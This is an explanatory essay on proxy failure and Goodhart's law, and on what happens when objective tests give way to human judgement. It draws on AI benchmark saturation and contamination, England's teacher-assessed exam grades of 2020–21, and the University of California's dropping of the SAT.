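# Proxy failure when objective tests give way to subjective judgement

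## How measures fail, and what replaces them

In proxy failure, a measure becomes less closely linked to what it stands for once someone uses it to select, reward or decide. Economists, education researchers, biologists and people who test AI systems have all described it, usually under different names and usually for numerical measures such as exam scores, body counts, citations and clicks. When a number fails this way, or is no longer available, a common remedy is to ask people for their judgement instead. But a person's judgement is also a measure, and its link to what it stands for can weaken too.

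The goal of an evaluation is what the evaluator wants to find out or promote, such as a pupil's grasp of chemistry or the safety of an AI system. Evaluators can rarely observe the goal directly, so they observe something else, the proxy, and act on that. An objective test is a proxy with a scoring rule that is fixed beforehand and gives the same result whoever applies it. Examples include multiple-choice papers and most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. A subjective assessment is a proxy whose result depends on the judgement of a person, or of a model standing in for one. Examples include a teacher's estimate of a pupil's grade and a reviewer's opinion of a piece of code.

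### What "objective" describes

Objectivity in this sense describes only how a test is scored. People have already used judgement to choose what to test. A machine can mark a spelling test with perfect consistency, but an employer who uses the marks to pick report-writers may still pick badly.

In measurement theory, reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different judges, agree. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, illustrates the difference with an imaginary coding benchmark. Its scores are so stable that the rankings barely change between runs. But its designers took the items from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top-ranked models are the ones that trained on that site. The benchmark therefore measures memory for particular solutions.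 It would be wrong to conclude from the scores that these models can code, and adding more items from the same site would only make that conclusion look more precise.

Under the chapter's strict causal definition, a test is valid for a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Evaluators can't establish this from scores alone, because different causal structures can produce identical data, so they have to collect other evidence, some of which is opinion. For example, experts judge from the items in a "reasoning" benchmark whether it covers reasoning or only arithmetic, and researchers can check whether an automatic coding test picks out good code by comparing its scores with expert reviews of the same code. A judgement can therefore be valid when an objective test is not, and evaluators sometimes need the judgement to find out that the test is invalid.

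Measurement errors also come in two kinds. Bias is error in a consistent direction, as when a marker favours long essays. Noise is scatter between judges or occasions, as when the same marker is harsher on Friday than on Monday. Averaging over more judges reduces noise but not a bias they share. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats an AI system's benchmark score as the sum of its true quality, a systematic bias, and a noise term that grows as the benchmark gets worse. It classes training-data leaks and deliberate optimisation as bias, so rerunning a leaked test many times does not remove the error caused by the leak.

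### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known statement of the problem in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote similarly about social statistics that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it was supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant think Campbell arguably has the better claim to having made the point first.

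Most people now quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 critique of auditing in British universities.

Goodhart's claim is about a correlation that stops holding. Campbell adds damage to the thing measured. When a school teaches to the test, its scores become less informative and its teaching may also get worse. Campbell restricts his claim to quantitative indicators, but Strathern does not restrict hers, so it also applies to an inspector's verdict on a school, which is a measure that schools can aim at.

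### Regulators, agents and rats

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that these laws and several related ones describe a single mechanism. A regulator rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for its goal, and the agents either pursue the proxy or survive by having more of it.

In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats. The piles of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials opened the scheme to the public and paid one cent per tail instead. Residents brought in thousands. Then people noticed live rats without tails, and some residents had started breeding rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged. The colonial government was the regulator and the residents were the agents. Tails were a plausible enough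 proxy for fewer rats until the bounty gave residents a reason to supply tails without reducing the number of rats.

John and colleagues give three reasons why regulators mostly can't reward the goal directly. First, many goals can't be observed at reasonable cost (a continuous rat census, for example, was not feasible). Second, no regulator can foresee everything agents might do. Third, a regulator that has to choose consistently between options needs to rank them, which in effect puts them on one scale, however rich the information used. The third reason applies to an admissions panel as much as to an exam board, because even after an hour's discussion of a candidate the panel has to say yes or no.

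In their account, a proxy comes under pressure to fail when it has consequences for the agents and can be raised without serving the goal. Some actions serve the goal but don't affect the proxy, some raise both, and some raise only the proxy. Rewarding the proxy draws effort towards the last group, particularly when those actions are easy, and away from the first. Higher stakes increase the pressure. The agents need not intend any of this, since selection alone will favour whatever raises the proxy most efficiently. Their account also supposes that more complex systems offer more of these shortcuts, but it acknowledges that nobody has yet tested this rigorously.

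Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. Where only relative standing counts, as with school grades, agents may push everyone's score up together, and the inflated scores can stay informative. A regulator that is itself under pressure will also tend to correct a bad proxy before long. A firm that rewards the wrong indicators, for example, eventually runs out of money. John and colleagues expect the most persistent failures in institutions that face few such constraints.

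One of the twenty commentaries published with the article, by Haig, addresses the choice between tests and judges. Institutions have moved many important decisions from subjective impressions to metrics, usually on the grounds that impressions are often unjust and in that sense corrupt. Haig's view is that metrics bring their own corruption, which is proxy failure. According to John and colleagues' reply, Haig also argues that students can hack "objective" criteria far more easily than subjective ones. Students ask for an exact syllabus and explicit marking rules, and they can optimise for every rule they get. People may strive harder for real excellence when they do not know how someone will judge them.

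In their reply, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) took the commentaries as support for the idea of one core phenomenon. They largely agreed with Haig's point and suggested that some resistance to proxy failure may come from criteria that agents cannot read in advance.

This argument is about incentives and has no experiment behind it. One of the original article's stock examples also gives a reason for caution. A peahen choosing a mate has no published criteria, but the male's display is still a proxy that can drift away from the quality it is supposed to signal. People can also learn a judge's preferences with practice, as a student does after having ten essays marked by the same teacher. Vague criteria also make it harder for a candidate to show that a judge applied them unfairly.

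The reply also distinguishes between open and closed proxy failure. In open proxy failure, the proxy was poor from the start, for reasons unrelated to anyone's pursuit of it. In closed proxy failure, the usual sense of "proxy failure", a decent proxy got worse because people optimised for it. The two can need opposite remedies. Relying more on a crude proxy may help if nobody is gaming it, but relying more on a gamed proxy makes things worse.

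### Four mechanisms

John and colleagues describe the general pressure that makes proxies fail. Manheim and Garrabrant had earlier identified four ways the statistical link between a goal and its proxy can break, and these often occur together.

The regressional variant can occur without misconduct. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, so the applicant with the top exam score is probably able and probably also had a lucky day. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

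In the extremal variant, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, and a damage forecast based on normal readings will then be wrong in the worst storms.

The causal variant comes from the regulator's own intervention. Pupils who score well on one test tend to score well on another. If a teacher drills pupils in general test-taking technique, the drilling changes part of what the two scores had in common, and a pupil's result on one test probably becomes a weaker guide to the result on the other.

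The last variant, the adversarial one, involves agents with goals of their own. The cobra effect is named after a possibly legendary case in which British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

These failures can also occur when the proxy is a person's judgement rather than a number from a fixed rule. A marker who learned to grade on ordinary student essays may misread one far outside that range, which is an extremal failure. An interviewer swayed by a candidate's charm is an example of adversarial failure.

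### A worked example

A numerical example can show the effect of replacing a test with a judge. Let the goal G be real ability, which follows a bell curve across candidates with a standard deviation of 1. The test score is G plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the judge's rating is G plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both measures are unbiased, and the noise is independent of ability.

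Independent variances add, so the standard deviation is √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12, for test scores and √(1 + 2.25), or 1.80, for the judge's scores. Each measure's correlation with G is 1 divided by its standard deviation, which gives 0.89 for the test and 0.55 for the judge. For someone two standard deviations above average on the test, the best estimate of G is twice the correlation, or 1.79. For someone the same distance above average in the judge's scores, the best estimate is only 1.11. Both estimates fall short of 2 because of the regressional effect, which occurs even when nobody cheats.

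A candidate may be able to raise either score without raising G, for example by memorising leaked questions or flattering the judge. An employer who assumes the scores are honest, and weighs them correctly on that assumption, will credit this candidate with an extra 0.80 of ability for each unit of padding on the test, but only 0.31 for each unit with the judge. Padding the more accurate measure raises the employer's estimate more because the employer has good reason to trust that measure. To pass for someone two standard deviations above average, a candidate of average ability and average luck needs 2.24 units on the test or 3.61 with the judge. Which is easier depends on how hard it is to add a unit to each score, and correlations calculated before the padding began don't measure that difficulty.

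If every candidate pads their score by the same amount, the scores rise but the ranking stays the same. Padding makes the test less informative when the amount varies between candidates. If it varies with a standard deviation of 1.41, unrelated to ability, the test's correlation with G drops from 0.89 to 0.55, the same as that of a judge whom nobody has tried to flatter. If the amount varies less than that, the gamed test is still the better guide, so proof that some people are gaming a test is not enough reason to prefer judgement.

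Averaging the scores of nine judges with independent errors would reduce the noise to 0.5, the same as in the ungamed test. But if the judges all enjoy the same flattery, averaging would leave all of the padding in the score.

### Four ways to lose a test

Gaming is only one reason an evaluator can end up without a usable test, and the reason affects what the evaluator then has to use judgement for.

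A test saturates when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is across 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. They chose mainly benchmarks that large developers cite in their own reports, then added some from widely cited papers and others to fill gaps so that they could compare different designs.

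Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark, divided by the gap's standard error. The standard error is roughly the gap that a finite number of questions would produce by chance. The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal, and falls quickly towards 0 as the gap grows beyond its standard error. An index of 0.7 or more, meaning a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more counts as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

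The ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than the count of 29. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, so a 400-question test counts as 20. If the leader on such a test scores 90% and the fifth model 88%, the index is 0.96, which is very high. With all 400 questions counted, it would be 0.44, which is moderate. When the team made this comparison across all their benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. Counting every question can only lower the index, so 29 is towards the upper end of what the data would support.

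The index also cannot fully separate saturation from stagnation, where the leading models have similar scores well below any real ceiling, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. Models may therefore be stuck on some of the 29 tests.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* examined what might keep a benchmark useful for longer. It found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private test sets, and Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides for the paper, list private test sets among the safeguards that do not prevent saturation. The evidence is too weak for that claim, because 56 of the benchmarks were public and only 4 were private, and a sample of four could miss quite a large effect. The study also found no clear difference between closed-ended and open-ended benchmarks, and this result has better support because it compares 28 with 31. Benchmarks written by experts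 were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger tests also looked less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

Saturation can be good news, because if the test was valid, the models have learned to do the task. According to the slides, the worst case is a saturated benchmark with known validity problems, because it leaves people confident that they have settled a question about ability when they have not. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had at least one documented quality problem.

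Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, makes high scores false, and so does deliberate gaming. This differs from saturation, where high scores on a valid test are still accurate but no longer help rank the systems. Esposito and Zhang separate the two losses in their model of a single test item. An item discriminates best when its difficulty is close to what the leading systems can do, and it loses power as they improve beyond that level. Its remaining power then shrinks in proportion to how far the item has leaked or developers have trained towards it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, suffered from training exposure and also from faulty tests that rejected correct answers.

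Replacing lost test items also takes judgement, because someone has to write questions that are hard for the best systems but still have a defensible answer. Esposito and Zhang argue that the people able to do this are scarce and get more expensive as systems improve. The steepening cost is an assumption of their model, and their supporting data on pay come from micro1, a company with a commercial interest in that kind of expert labour. Although this evidence is weak, a new objective test still depends on expert opinion.

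The other two ways of losing a test have nothing to do with the quality of its questions. An authority may withdraw the test, by cancelling an exam or no longer asking for the results. The test may have been as valid as ever when it was withdrawn, and if it returns, researchers can compare what it would have shown with what the judges concluded in the meantime. Alternatively, evaluators may become unable to run the test because it is too expensive, the people it needs will not take part, or no safe version of the task exists. A developer may then survey its own staff on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Without a score to compare with the answers, any bias the respondents share will be hard to detect.

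## School exams in England replaced by teachers' grades, 2020 and 2021

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Pupils sit GCSEs at about 16 and A-levels at about 18, and universities choose applicants largely by their A-level grades. Teachers' judgement replaced the exams in 2020 and 2021, and exams returned in 2022. The grade scale stayed the same throughout, so the episode is a rough natural experiment in replacing a test with subjective judgement and then bringing the test back. It is rough because the pandemic also disrupted teaching.

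### A grade and a rank order

Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked every school and college to judge what grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject if the exams had gone ahead. It also asked them to rank the pupils within each grade in each subject. At least two members of staff had to sign off the grades and rankings, and schools were not supposed to disclose them to pupils or parents.

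Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) justifies the ranking on the grounds that teachers are better at comparing two pupils they know than at comparing one pupil with an abstract idea of a grade B. A teacher who puts a whole class one grade too high still has the pupils in the right order. In the earlier studies that Ofqual reviewed, teachers got about half of grades right, overestimated a third and underestimated a sixth, but the correlation between their estimates and the actual results was between 0.76 and 0.85. Ofqual therefore decided to keep the teachers' order and, in most cases, replace their grades.

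### The standardisation model

For each subject at each school, a statistical model predicted what share of the class should reach a given grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who reached that grade in the previous three years (for A-levels), p is the share of those pupils predicted to reach it based on how pupils nationally with similar GCSE results did, and q is the same prediction for the class of 2020. The difference q − p adjusts for the 2020 class being stronger or weaker than earlier ones. The factor r, between 0 and 1, shrinks this adjustment where many pupils have no GCSE record on file.

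In Ofqual's worked example, 6 of a school's 89 past pupils got an A*, so c is 6.7%. With q at 6.5%, p at 5.2% and r at 0.89, P is 7.9%. That is 2.8 pupils in a class of 35, so the top three in the teachers' ranking get an A*. Finally, Ofqual moved the grade boundaries for the whole country to keep national results in line with earlier years.

The formula does not include the grades that teachers submitted. The model used them only where a school had few pupils in a subject, because a few past results are a poor basis for prediction. If the average of current and past entries was below about 15 pupils, the model gave the teachers' grades some weight, and for the smallest groups it used only those grades.

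The formula could deny an A* to an outstanding pupil at a weak school. At a school where nobody got an A* in the previous three years, this year's class might resemble the earlier ones except that one brilliant pupil has replaced one with no real chance of an A*. In Ofqual's example data, 36% of pupils whose GCSE results were in the top tenth went on to get an A*. The brilliant pupil therefore adds at most 0.36 of an A* to the school's prediction, whatever the size of the class, and this rounds down to none. Unless the national adjustment helped, the pupil would not have got an A* even if the teachers had ranked them first.

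### Four days in August

Pupils received the model's A-level grades on 13 August 2020. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), 39.1% of the 718,276 grades were lower than the teachers' grades, 58.7% were the same and 2.2% were higher. Ofqual's counts imply that about two-thirds of A-level students had at least one grade lowered. Most of these changes were by a single grade, which can be enough for a student to lose a university place.

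On 15 August Ofqual published criteria for appeals based on mock exams, then retracted them, as an MP recalled at a House of Commons hearing. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Pupils got the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's. The government's announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020), cited "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes" and anomalies that Ofqual had not anticipated.

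Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, disputed part of this in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*. He told MPs in September that Ofqual had known about the problem of bright pupils in low-attaining schools. It estimated that the problem affected about 0.2% of grades, but could not tell in advance which ones, and relied on appeals to correct them. Taylor thought a better algorithm would not have saved the policy, because students would not accept a lower grade based on a ranking and a forecast when they had never been able to sit the exam. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had also withdrawn similar models.

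Taylor had an interest in saying that no regulator could have succeeded, but the model's structure supports the point about individuals. An exam can also give someone the wrong grade, through a harsh marker or unlucky questions, but the candidate's own answers still count towards the result. In 2020 a pupil's grade depended on how other pupils at the same school had done in 2017, 2018 and 2019. A model can be accurate across a country, and even reduce unfairness between schools, and still treat an individual in a way few people would accept for themselves. Before any results came out, 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation had supported the aims of standardisation.

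### How far the top grades rose

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the exam boards, publishes A-level results each August. The table shows the share of entries in England that received an A or A*, and the number of extra top grades per 100 entries compared with 2019.

| Year | Basis of the grades | A or A* (%) | Extra per 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2 | – |
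| 2020 | Teachers' grades, or the model's if higher | 38.1 | 12.9 |
| 2021 | Teachers' grades | 44.3 | 19.1 |
| 2022 | Exams, with lenient grading | 35.9 | 10.7 |
| 2023 | Exams, with grading close to 2019 | 26.5 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | Exams | 27.6 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | Exams | 28.2 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | Exams | 28.3 | 3.1 |

The extra 12.9 top grades per 100 in 2020 came to roughly 93,000 in total. From 2018 to 2019, the share of top grades had fallen by about one point. Letting pupils keep the higher of two grades explains little of the rise, because the model had raised only 2.2% of grades, so it could have added at most 2.2 points. Better learning is also an unlikely explanation, because the pupils of 2021 had lost more classroom time than those of 2020 but got more top grades.

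In 2021 teachers used a range of evidence to assess the standard pupils were already working at, instead of predicting an exam result. Teachers may have been more generous because they knew their grades would not be statistically adjusted, or because they tested pupils only on what they had managed to teach. The national figures can't separate these explanations.

The return of exams did not by itself bring the average grade down after 2021. Exam boards set new grade boundaries each year, using statistical predictions and senior examiners' views of pupils' work. EdCentral's *A levels regional inequalities widen as England reverses grade inflation* reports that Ofqual told boards to bring the 2023 results back towards earlier levels. Wales and Northern Ireland had restored exams too, but 34% of Welsh entries still got an A or A* in 2023, against 26.5% in 2019, and in Northern Ireland the share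 was 38%, against 29%. Exams restored central control over grades, which England used sooner than Wales and Northern Ireland did.

The slow rise since 2023 shows how hard it is to interpret an average even when exams are running. In 2025 Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told the PA news agency that the standard had not changed and that a "smaller, smarter cohort" explained the better results, The Independent reported. England's top grades rose slightly again in 2026 (Whittaker, 2026, *A-level results 2026*), but JCQ (2026) counted 2.4% more A-level students than the year before across England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The 2026 rise therefore did not come with a smaller cohort, though the students may still have been abler.

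### Inflation without dishonesty

Grades can rise this far without any teacher cheating. If 200 pupils in 100 schools each had an even chance of a B or a C, exams would give about 100 of them a B. If their teachers all gave them the benefit of the doubt, all 200 would get a B, and nobody could show that any one of those grades was wrong.

Ofqual's interviews suggest that something like this happened. Almost all the teachers said they had predicted how a pupil would perform on a "good day", although they knew that every year some pupils have a bad day. Each teacher could see their own class but not the national distribution, so they couldn't tell that thousands of colleagues were making similarly generous predictions. A strict teacher would also have put their own pupils at a disadvantage in competing for university places, without visibly reducing national grade inflation.

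Teachers also overestimated grades before the pandemic. Ofqual had compared estimated and actual grades for 332,300 pupils who took GCSE English with one exam board in 2011. Teachers expected 77.2% to get a C or better, and 65.2% did. The overestimate was 12 percentage points at grade C but only 3.4 at grade A and 1.5 at grade F. Grade C mattered most to pupils, and to schools, because the government judged schools by it. The larger gap at C fits the idea that proxies come under more pressure when the stakes are higher, although many pupils were also close to the C boundary, which would widen the gap there anyway.

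### Private schools, state schools and bias

Ofqual's figures for 2020 show how the share of A and A* grades changed at different types of school. All columns are percentages of entries except the last, which gives the rise from 2019 in percentage points.

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020, model | 2020, final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.3 | 48.7 | 60.4 | 17.1 |
| Selective state | 36.0 | 37.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
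| Academy (state) | 23.1 | 25.4 | 35.9 | 12.8 |
| Sixth-form college | 21.9 | 22.0 | 31.5 | 9.7 |
| Further education college | 12.3 | 13.7 | 23.9 | 11.6 |

The model favoured private schools because it left teachers' grades for small classes largely unchanged. About 8% of private-school entries were in small groups, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges. Withdrawing the model increased private schools' advantage further. The gap between private schools and sixth-form colleges was 21.4 points in 2019, 26.7 under the model and 28.9 in the final grades.

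Private schools have more pupils near the A boundary, so the same leniency lifts more of them over it. Their teachers were therefore not necessarily the most generous. The share of grades at C or above rose by 8.6 percentage points at private schools and by 16.3 at further education colleges.

Ofqual also analysed the 2020 results for bias and found no evidence that the final grades systematically disadvantaged pupils by background or by protected characteristics such as ethnicity. However, *Systematic divergence between teacher and test-based assessment* (Lee and Newton, 2021) reviewed wider research comparing teachers' assessments with test results. According to The Independent, bias against poorer pupils and those with special educational needs was a common finding.

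These studies measure bias as the difference between teachers' grades and test scores, so the bias could in principle be in the tests. Ofqual's *Bias in teacher assessment results* (2021) argues that teachers are the more likely source because subjective marking leaves more room for bias. This is a reasonable presumption, but there were few studies, and Ofqual acknowledged that journals may have been more willing to publish those that found an effect.

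### Predicted grades

British universities had relied on teachers' forecasts long before 2020, because most students apply before they have their A-level results. In a study published by the lecturers' union UCU (2016), the economist Gill Wyness found that only 16% of applicants had accurate predictions. About 75% did worse than predicted and 9% did better.

UCU's *Call for university applications overhaul* explains that Wyness's 16% figure is based on each applicant's best three A-levels together. It therefore makes predictions of single grades look less accurate than they are. If a teacher has a one in two chance of getting each grade right, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all three right is one in eight, or 12.5%. The 16% is thus compatible with the earlier finding that about half of individual estimates are correct.

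Predictions for university applications also serve a different purpose from the 2020 grades, and the admissions service has encouraged teachers to make them optimistic. If teachers overpredict everyone's grades by a similar amount, an admissions officer can allow for it. Wonkhe's *The problem of predicting A levels* describes the errors as broadly consistent in size and direction. The analyst Mark Corver goes further in *Predicted grades and university admissions*, arguing that the charges of damaging inaccuracy and of harm to equality are both "very likely false".

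Wyness also found that disadvantaged applicants were more likely than others to be overpredicted overall, but that among high achievers they were more likely to be underpredicted, according to Times Higher Education's *Report urges change to UK's 'inaccurate' predicted grades system*. An admissions officer who lowered every prediction by the same amount would make things worse for disadvantaged high achievers.

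### Did teachers still rank pupils correctly?

If every pupil's grade rises by about the same amount, the ranking stays intact, at least until many pupils reach the top grade. But if some teachers are generous and others strict, equally good pupils at different schools get different grades, which makes the national ranking less accurate even if each teacher has ranked their own class perfectly. Ofqual gave this inconsistency as its main reason for standardising grades.

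The best check on ranking comes from the National Reference Test, which a sample of pupils take in English and maths shortly before their GCSEs. Ofqual calculated how often the test and the GCSE put a pupil on the same side of a grade boundary. At grade 7 in English, they agreed for 84.1% of pupils in 2019. In 2020 they agreed for 83.8% under the model's grades and 81.3% under the final grades. Grade 7 in English was the only one of six boundaries where agreement differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between the two sets of 2020 grades. At grade 4 in maths, agreement was 87.1% in 2019 and 87.6% under the final grades of 2020.

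The disagreements did become more lopsided. In English, the share of pupils who reached grade 7 at GCSE but not on the reference test rose from 9.3% to 13.2%. This would be expected if teachers lowered the standard but mostly kept pupils in the same order. However, the evidence covers only GCSEs in two subjects in 2020, not A-levels or the higher grades awarded in 2021. Checking agreement at a grade boundary also misses most small errors in ranking.

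Ofqual tested its model on 2019 data. Excluding very small groups, the model put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But the tests assumed that the rank orders were correct, so they provide limited evidence about teachers' ranking. Ofqual also found that the model's accuracy in predicting exact grades was broadly similar to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. This is partly a criticism of exams, since another examiner might have given the same script a different grade.

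Teachers had evidence that an exam lacks, including two years of classwork and knowledge of who had been ill on the day of a mock. But in a survey reported by FE Week, 15% of staff had trouble getting evidence they wanted to use. Heads of schools and colleges gave the final grades an average confidence rating of 84.5, while teachers gave them 74.

Even if teachers rank pupils perfectly, grades become less useful when too many pupils share the top one. The number of students with an A* in every A-level they took almost doubled, from 7,688 in 2019 to 14,568 in 2020. As with a saturated benchmark, universities could not use grades to tell these students apart. There is strong evidence that average grades were inflated and that grades separated the best pupils less well, but much weaker evidence that teachers put pupils in the wrong order.

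## University admissions without the SAT and ACT

American universities also stopped relying on the SAT and the ACT in 2020, and many continued without them after the pandemic. Pupils take these national exams near the end of high school. The SAT has a maths section and a reading and writing section, which together give a score from 400 to 1600. The ACT's top score is 36. The maths sections of both exams cover only Algebra I, Geometry and Algebra II, according to UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025). The University of California (UC) requires applicants to have taken those three courses, so it could use a maths score to check whether they had learned what their school records listed.

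American teachers set their students' grades without a common exam, and universities combine these grades into a grade point average (GPA), where 4.0 means straight As.

### Why universities dropped the tests

GBH (2024) reported that some universities had begun to move away from the tests before 2020 because wealthier students often score higher. Then the pandemic closed many test sites, and hundreds of colleges became test-optional, letting applicants choose whether to send a score. UC became test-free, so its admissions staff do not consider scores at all.

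The University of California (UC) dropped the SAT and ACT against its own professors' advice. *The Misguided War on the SAT* (Leonhardt, 2024) reports that a faculty task force concluded in 2020 that test scores predicted success at UC better than school grades did. The task force recommended keeping the tests until UC could build its own exam. It also warned that more students might drop out and that first-year grades might fall, according to *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (CalMatters, 2026). Kum-Kum Bhavnani, the chair of UC's Academic Senate, called the SAT racist but wanted to keep it because she thought UC prevented a racist effect by treating the score as only one of 14 factors. The regents, who govern UC, voted unanimously to drop the tests because they decided that the benefits did not outweigh the advantage the tests seemed to give rich students. The first class that UC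 chose without scores entered in autumn 2021.

### What readers used instead

UC San Diego's working group reports that two readers score each applicant's file from 1 (best) to 5, based on grades, courses, short essays and activities. If they differ by more than one point, a third reader decides the score. The campus hires over 200 outside readers a year, trains them on sample files, and dismisses some whose scores too often need a third reading. These precautions improve reliability but can't correct an error the readers share, such as trusting an inflated transcript.

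The readers' scores depend heavily on grades. For the class of 2020, the correlation between a reader's score and an applicant's GPA rank within their own school was −0.72 (negative because 1 is the best score). It was −0.79 in 2021, the first year without test scores, and −0.81 in 2024. School rank therefore accounted for 52% of the variation in readers' scores in 2020 and 66% in 2024 (the squares of the correlations). Because teachers assign the grades, much of a reader's overall impression is a summary of teachers' earlier judgements.

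Comparing applicants from the same school gives some protection against grade inflation. Ofqual used teachers' rankings for the same purpose. But such comparisons don't show whether the best pupil at one school knows as much as an average pupil at another. The working group tested whether California's high schools graded to the same standard and found strong evidence that they didn't.

The task force had already found substantial grade inflation in 2020, and the working group thinks the pandemic probably accelerated it, since many classes moved to pass/fail marks and teachers felt pressure to be lenient. Economists disagree about how much this matters. At a regents' meeting in November 2026, John Friedman of Brown University said that inflation had made school grades less useful, because so many applicants are now at or near 4.0. The Los Angeles Times' *The Ivy League brought back the SAT.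 Should UC follow?* (2026) reports that Jesse Rothstein of UC Berkeley replied that new research by Michal Kurlaender had found no decline over 15 years in how well school grades predict results at UC. Both could be right, because inflation does the most harm where many pupils share the top grade, and the most selective colleges choose mainly from those pupils.

### Remedial maths at San Diego

In November 2025 the working group reported that the number of first-year students with maths below high-school level had risen from 32 to 921 in five years. The 921 made up about one in eight of the 2025 class. About one in twelve were below middle-school level, meaning they had gaps in material that Californian schools teach by about age 14.

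These figures come from course placement. Students who need maths for their degree take a placement exam unless they have a test score or course credit that exempts them. The weakest students go into remedial courses called Math 2 and, since 2024, Math 3B. *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses*, published by the UCSD Department of Mathematics, lists the yearly numbers. In the table, "high-need schools" are Californian public schools where more than 75% of pupils are poor, in foster care or still learning English.

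| Autumn | First-year students | In remedial maths (%) | In any course below calculus (%) | From high-need schools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,997 | 0.8 | 14.4 | 17.3 |
| 2020 | 6,449 | 0.5 | 13.9 | 12.6 |
| 2021 | 7,516 | 2.5 | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| 2022 | 6,551 | 6.0 | 28.3 | 27.3 |
| 2023 | 6,992 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 26.5 |
| 2024 | 7,319 | 12.5 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| 2025 | 7,799 | 11.8 | 16.5 | 19.9 |

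The remedial students' need for extra maths teaching was hard to predict from their school records. In 2024 more than a quarter of the students in Math 2 had a 4.0 average in high-school maths. Of those below middle-school level, 94% had gone beyond the minimum courses, and 42% had completed precalculus or calculus. Among the students it placed, the campus found a correlation of only about 0.25 between school maths grades and placement results. The correlation was weak partly because admissions readers had already picked these students largely for their good grades, so the grades did not vary much.

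For 2025 the campus tried to solve the problem with grades alone. It calculated a maths-only GPA and turned away several hundred applicants to maths-heavy degrees, but the number of remedial students did not fall. The working group now wants a "Math Index", a model that estimates each applicant's chance of needing remedial maths from their grades, courses and high school. As with Ofqual's model in 2020, an applicant's result would depend partly on how earlier pupils from the same school had done.

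### Why the San Diego figures can't isolate the tests

UC San Diego's working group attributed the rise in remedial students to the pandemic, the end of testing, grade inflation and the campus's larger intake from high-need schools. That intake doubled in 2022 and accounted for 159 of that year's 199 extra remedial students. But the working group's counts imply that the remedial share also rose among students from other schools, from 1.3% in 2021 to 6.9% in 2025.

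The first class admitted without scores had also spent its last school year in the pandemic. The share of its students in remedial courses was 2.5%, up from 0.5%. This rise came before the campus took more students from high-need schools, but either the pandemic or the missing scores could have caused it. A year later, all three causes were present.

All of UC dropped the tests, so other campuses don't provide a clean comparison either. Heads of mathematics elsewhere in UC reported that the number of students not ready for precalculus had doubled or tripled since 2019, a far smaller rise than San Diego's. Dropping the tests can't explain that difference by itself.

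The measurement also changed. In 2024 the mathematics department raised its standard for entering precalculus and banned calculators from the placement exam, having previously only discouraged them. The remedial share rose by 5.5 percentage points that year, nearly half of the total rise since 2020. Meanwhile the share of students in any course below calculus fell, and by 2025 was close to its 2019 level. Campaign for College Opportunity's *Only Inquiry and Evidence—Not the SAT* criticises the campus for not disclosing these changes. The UCSD Department of Mathematics replied that calculators had at most a minor effect, and that the new standard was needed because 34% of students in one precalculus course had failed it in autumn 2023. That failure rate suggests the earlier remedial counts were too low. The department made no such changes between 2020 and 2022, when the remedial share grew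 twelvefold.

UC dropped the verbal half of the SAT too, yet the share of San Diego students who needed extra writing courses was about 19% in both 2018 and 2024. This is evidence against the claim that dropping the tests caused a general collapse in standards, but it is weak because the campus had also replaced its writing exam with a process that considers students' own views of which course they belong in.

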